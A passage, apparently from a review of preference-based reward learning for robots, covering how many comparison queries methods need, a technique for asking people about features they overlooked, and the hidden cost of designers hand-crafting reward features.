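| *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* | network, 200 directions | 68 | program with 5–15% errors | probability given to held-out answers |

Tien and colleagues' networks predicted answers well but still failed at the tasks, so these measures are not interchangeable. The subspace paper also used its learned rewards to train robots on recorded data, and these robots performed as well as or slightly worse than robots trained on the true reward. But the robots performed similarly across all five methods, even though some methods' rewards had predicted answers much better than others. Training on recorded data may hide errors in a reward, because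 a robot can do well by copying the recordings if they are mostly good.

The tasks differ in difficulty too. One of the 12 uses a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. Tien and colleagues also tried this robot, and their learned reward roughly matched the true one with 7,140 comparisons or more. They think this worked because the true reward is simple. It depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives directly. Feeding someone without spilling depends on several conditions at once. A low count for learning that faster is better is weak evidence of how many answers a robot would need to learn a passenger's taste in driving.

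### Asking about features that a person overlooked

Sometimes the right feature is on the list, but the person paid no attention to it while teaching. Merker and colleagues address this problem in their October 2026 paper. Their robot starts from demonstrations, which might show it reliably how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop but not how far to stay from a person. A separate method from their earlier work sorts the features into three groups: well taught, underspecified and irrelevant. The robot then rebuilds its starting belief, treating each group differently:

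- For well-taught features, it keeps what the demonstrations showed.
- It discards what the demonstrations suggested about the underspecified features, so that any weight is possible again.
- For irrelevant features, it concentrates the weights near zero, by an amount that depends on how irrelevant a language model judges each feature to be.

Most of the uncertainty is now about the underspecified features, so the same information-gain rule selects questions about them. The robot can also tell the person which features are uncertain and ask them to focus on those.

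If people follow that advice, the robot has to interpret their answers accordingly. In the passing example, the hurried candidate had a probability of 0.10 after the rider weighed both features and chose to stay behind. If the rider had looked only at the gap, the probabilities of the hurried, balanced and cautious candidates would be 0.26, 0.36 and 0.38. Someone who cares only about progress has no reason to prefer either drive when judging the gap alone, so the choice is much weaker evidence against the hurried candidate.

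In simulations with four relevant features and four distractors, the new starting belief gave 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest advantage, 30.8%, came after four questions in a scene with two underspecified features. The explanations helped less consistently. When only one feature was underspecified, they increased the reward at first, but it later declined because the robot kept learning about that feature and never learned to balance it against the others.

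In the 12-person user study described earlier, both the new starting belief and the explanations significantly increased the reward, and they worked better together than separately. Participants found questions with explanations easier to answer but did not significantly prefer them overall. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. The researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of features, so the study doesn't show how well people would do if the robot had to work out the grouping itself. In the simulations, wrongly treating a well-taught feature as underspecified made the robot do worse at first, because it threw away something it had already learned.

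The method would help with jerky steering only if the designer had already included a feature for it. It assumes that the designer's list covers everything the person cares about, and its questions cannot reveal a missing feature.

### The designer's share of the work

Good features supply knowledge that the robot would otherwise have to learn from answers. In one of Tien and colleagues' scratching experiments, the network received all the measurements needed to recognise a scratch, including the tool's current and previous positions and how hard it pressed, but still failed to learn what scratching was. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one feature that indicated whether a successful scratch had occurred, but writing that feature meant already having solved much of the problem.

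The same features also determine which preferences the robot can ever learn. Adding a few extra features in case they matter is practical. By the Cramér–Rao estimate used earlier, adding a fifth feature to four less than doubles the number of answers needed, so a designer who suspects that riders care about jerk can probably include it. Using 20 features would take about 40 times as many answers as using four, and irrelevant features could also introduce misleading correlations.

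The published query counts leave out the time that designers spend on this work. The collision feature in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, for example, is

−exp(−(7 · Δx² + 3 · Δy²))

where Δx and Δy are the sideways and forward distances between the cars. The researchers chose the constants 7 and 3 to match the proportions of a car. Someone had to think of this formula, scale it against the other features and check that it produced sensible drives, and a new task needs new formulas. The studies report how many questions people answered but not how many hours this preparation took.

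Whether designing the features is worthwhile depends largely on how many people will use the robot. Suppose the design takes 40 hours and answering a question takes 20 seconds. The design time per user is then equivalent to about seven answers if the robot has 1,000 users, and 720 answers if it has ten, which is roughly the size of many of these studies.
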